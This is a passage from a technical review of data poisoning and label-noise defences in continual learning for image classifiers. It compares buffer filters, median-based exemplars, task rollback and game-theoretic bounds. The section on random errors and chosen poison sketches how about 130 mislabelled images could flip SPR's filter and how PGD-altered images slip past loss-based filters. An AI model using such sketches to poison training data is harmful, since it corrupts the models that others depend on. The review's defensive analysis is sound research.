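| PuriDivER | 61.3 | 59.2 | 52.4 | 61.6 | 47.1 |

The storage rule accounts for most of the gain, but it depends heavily on α. With 20% random label errors, raising a fixed α from 0.5 to 0.6 cut accuracy from 60.5% to 29.5%. The share of correct labels in the buffer fell from over 95% to under 50%, far below the 80% that random selection would give, because a rule that selects mainly unusual examples collects the mislabelled ones.

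In these experiments, all tasks shared the same classes in different proportions, so they didn't test new classes, the hardest case for a filter based on loss. Bang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with separate classes in each task, letting PuriDivER store 1,000 images to match SPR's two buffers. PuriDivER reached 61.2% with 20% random errors, compared with 43.9% for SPR. With 40% paired errors, its lead was only 2.5 points. Their tables include no run on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, so PuriDivER's effect on accuracy with clean data is unknown.

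### Random errors and chosen poison

Random label errors are easier to filter than errors that all come from one class, because they are spread across many classes. Suppose ten classes are equally common and 60% of the labels are wrong at random. Of the images labelled "cat", 40% are cats, and each of the other nine classes supplies about 7%. Cats are still by far the largest group, as SPR assumes. If the mislabelled images are all dogs, dogs become the largest group once they make up more than half of the images labelled "cat".

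An attacker could use a small number of mislabelled images to outnumber the correct ones in a single SPR comparison. SPR examines 500 images at a time, so with two equally common labels it compares about 250 per label. If 130 of the 250 images labelled "cat" are dogs, the filter could keep the dogs and reject the cats. Those 130 images are under 3% of a CIFAR-10 class. Kluss and Bunzel's label exchange would leave no correctly labelled images in the attacked task.

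Correcting labels can also spread an attack. If the network has learned from poisoned data that black cats are dogs, it confidently predicts "dog" for a correctly labelled image of a black cat, which gives that image a high loss. PuriDivER would then move the correct label towards "dog".

Images altered by PGD are even harder to catch because their labels are correct. Once a network has fitted them, as in Fowl and colleagues' experiments, their loss is also low, so a filter that removes high-loss images would keep nearly all of them.

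Random damage to the images is a much milder test than poisoning, because it does not push the weights in a direction that an attacker has chosen. Kuo, Harandi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Continually Learn Rapidly from Few and Noisy Data*, shuffled 10% to 50% of the pixels in handwritten digits, both in the stream and in the buffer. Their method, which learns a separate learning rate for each weight and each past task, lost less accuracy than experience replay.

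### A median in place of iCaRL's mean

A median is less sensitive than iCaRL's mean to a minority of extreme values. In the earlier example with classes at 0 and 90 degrees, placing 30% of class 1's exemplars at 90 degrees moved the class mean to about 23 degrees. Taking the median of each feature separately gives (1, 0), because 70% of the exemplars have exactly those values. Class 1 therefore stays at 0 degrees and the boundary at 45.

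A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the lowest and highest values of each feature and averages the rest. If six of 20 exemplars are bad, dropping six values from each end also gives (1, 0). Dropping only four from each end leaves two bad values among the remaining 12, and the result points to 11 degrees. The designer therefore has to guess the largest likely share of bad exemplars in advance.

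The median works less well when features vary within a class. The table uses the same standard deviation as before, 20 degrees.

| | Boundary | Error on class 1 | Error on class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, clean exemplars | 45° | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Mean, 30% bad | 57° | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Median, 30% bad | 51° | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Using the median instead of the mean removes roughly two thirds of the extra error on class 2, but it does more harm than the mean when over half of the exemplars are bad. If an attacker puts six bad exemplars at the front of a list and iCaRL later shortens the list to ten, 60% of the remaining exemplars are bad. The median of class 1 then lies at about 90 degrees, on top of class 2, while the mean lies at 56 degrees and still separates most images.

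Using a median is also less accurate on clean data. If features follow a bell curve, the median of 20 exemplars is only about as precise as the mean of 13. Herding makes this worse because it chooses exemplars to bring their mean, not their median, close to the class mean. In the earlier herding example with clean data, the mean of the first three exemplars is 0.47 from the true class mean, but their median is 1.00 away. A median also cannot correct a biased selection of genuine exemplars. When the bad image F distorts herding's choice, the median of the first four exemplars is 1.12 away, while their mean is only 0.71 away.

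These figures come from invented features. Kluss and Bunzel did not test a robust mean against their attacks on iCaRL, and how much one would help against a real attack is still unknown.

### Rejecting a whole task

Many standard defences assume that only a small part of the training data is bad. Pawlak and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail in continual learning, where an attacker may control an entire task. Their defence saves the network's weights before each task, trains on the task and then tests for poisoning. If it detects poisoning, it restores the saved weights and skips the task.

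The test runs the task's images through the network as it was before and after training. At each layer, it measures the distance between the two average activations (the numbers the layer outputs), and it keeps a running total of these distances across the layers. The total tends to rise more steeply when the task is poisoned. The test measures this rise as an angle and compares it with a threshold, which comes from several training runs on an early task that the operator assumes is clean.

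Pawlak and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 tasks of ten classes, using LwF and the two blurring attacks described earlier. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the test classified correctly for each of four ways of setting the threshold from the repeated runs.

| Threshold | Clean tasks | All classes blurred | Half the classes blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest angle | 97.8 | 80 | 60 |
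| 90th percentile | 97.8 | 85 | 70 |
| Largest angle minus the interquartile range | 91.1 | 95 | 70 |
| 75th percentile | 80.0 | 95 | 80 |

The test was therefore worse at detecting half-blurred tasks, which did more harm to later learning. With the 90th percentile, it missed 30% of them.

The published overall accuracy for this attack and threshold, 89.2%, matches a mixture of 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, not the stated 92% clean and 8% poisoned. With those numbers of tasks, 1 of 15 alarms would be false. If 8% of tasks were poisoned and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in four would be false. This estimate is uncertain because the false alarm rate comes from a single error on 45 clean tasks.

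A false alarm does serious harm in class-incremental learning, because a model that skips one of these tasks learns none of its ten classes. Pawlak and colleagues measured detection but did not report the model's accuracy after rollback. They tested the defence against blur, which an attacker can weaken to avoid detection, but not against PGD or wrong labels.

The blurring experiments showed that a clean buffer helps protect the other tasks. But if the buffer has already stored poisoned images, restoring the weights is not enough, because the network will train on those images again. Deleting them would not bring back the clean images they replaced. With reservoir sampling and two tasks of equal size, deleting the second task's images would leave about half of the original first-task memory.

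The program should therefore save the buffer along with the weights. A buffer of 500 CIFAR images takes up only about 1.5 megabytes. The program would also need a new detection threshold, since replay affects how far the activations move.

Defences built specifically for continual learning are rare. Pawlak and colleagues identify two earlier ones, both designed only for backdoors and not for attacks that cause general forgetting or prevent the model from learning a new class. One is Umer and Polikar's *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2023). The other, by Wang and co-workers, is for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model.

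### Repairing a network after an attack

Deleting bad examples from the buffer prevents further replay, but it does not undo the training already done on them. In the earlier reservoir example, 500 bad items were spread evenly among the first 10,000. By item 50,000, the program had replayed bad items about 1,300 times, and only five remained in the buffer to delete. Replaying clean examples later can repair some of this damage, though iCaRL's distillation may preserve it.

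Retraining without the bad data is the surest remedy, but a continual learner no longer has most of its old data. It could return to weights saved before the attack, but that also removes everything it has learned since. Or it could train a new network on the cleaned buffer alone. Kim and colleagues tested a version of this with 500 filtered CIFAR-10 images. With 20% random label errors in the stream, a network trained from scratch reached 36.5% accuracy, while one that started from the weights SPR had trained without labels reached 43.9%.

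Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of particular training examples without retraining the model from scratch. *ErrorEraser* (2025) applies this to wrong labels in continual learning. It estimates the data distribution, uses the estimate to find labels that are probably wrong, and changes the model's decisions around representative examples of those errors. It is meant to correct noisy labels, which is easier than removing poison designed to look normal.

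Unlearning also requires a record of the data to be unlearned. In the reservoir example, about 475 of the 500 bad items never entered the buffer or had left it by item 10,000. An operator who discovers the attack later can inspect those items only if someone kept a separate copy of the stream.

### Attack and defence as a repeated game

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study which attacks a learner can withstand in the long run. They model each task as a round of a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. The attacker changes the task's data to increase the model's error, and the defender chooses how strongly to resist changes to the weights. The theory covers regularization, the family of methods that includes EWC, and not replay. After task t, the new weights are the w that minimizes

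average loss on task t + ½ (w − wₜ₋₁)ᵀ Hₜ (w − wₜ₋₁).

The matrix Hₜ sets the penalty for moving the weights in each direction. A larger penalty protects old knowledge and limits how far an attacker can move the weights, but it also slows learning from clean data.

The results depend on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large the changes are, and whether their average is nonzero, which Hu and Duan call a shift. An "unlimited" change here means the attacker's budget per task grows at least in proportion to the total number of tasks.

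| Poisoned tasks | Changes to the data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Shifted, of any size | None |
| A constant share | Unlimited, no shift | None |
| A fixed number | Unlimited, with or without a shift | Error falls to zero with detection |
| A constant share | Limited, no shift | Error falls to zero, and faster with a suitable Hₜ |

A frequent shift is so harmful because its effect doesn't average out. Suppose the correct value of a weight is 1, but an attacker poisons a third of the tasks so that they give 2. A learner that gives all tasks equal influence will approach 4/3, however many tasks arrive. Changes that average to zero tend to cancel out. The negative results apply only to updates of the form above, so they don't rule out a defence that also compares new data with a trusted memory.

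Hu and Duan propose task-to-task verification for rare attacks. It computes a score from the last two weight updates, cancelling the influence of earlier tasks so that an old attack does not cause false alarms. If the score is much higher than its recent average, the program discards both updates, because the score doesn't identify which of the two tasks was poisoned.

In a linear model, their bound on the remaining error is proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T the total. The rough reasoning is that an attack can escape detection only if its size is below a threshold that grows as √T. Each task has about 1/T of the influence on the final weights, so one undetected attack can move them by about 1/√T. K such attacks can move them by K/√T, and squaring this gives K²/T.

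The proof assumes that the attacker changes only labels and that all clean tasks have the same correct weights. Discarding two tasks then does little harm, because the model can learn the same weights from later tasks. In class-incremental learning, discarding two tasks could mean losing every class in them.

When attacks are frequent but limited and unshifted, the defender increases the penalty in the directions where changes to the data affect the weights most, because discarding tasks would leave almost nothing to learn from. This makes the attack less effective but slows learning in those directions.

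Hu and Duan also ran experiments with 100 tasks, ten of them poisoned with shifted changes. Their detector found every attack on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, where they trained only a final layer on top of a pretrained network, accuracy stayed close to that of a run without attacks. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so most of its 100 tasks cannot have introduced a new one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how harmful it is to discard a task that introduces a new class.

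Hu and Duan included iCaRL for comparison, without any added defence. It did better than plain EWC when attacks were rare, which they attribute to its clean exemplars. When attacks were frequent, it did worse than the regularization methods. They attribute this to its lack of a regularization term, though its distillation also restricts how far the network can change. Another likely reason is that frequent attacks also corrupt the exemplars, so iCaRL no longer has a clean memory to correct the damage.
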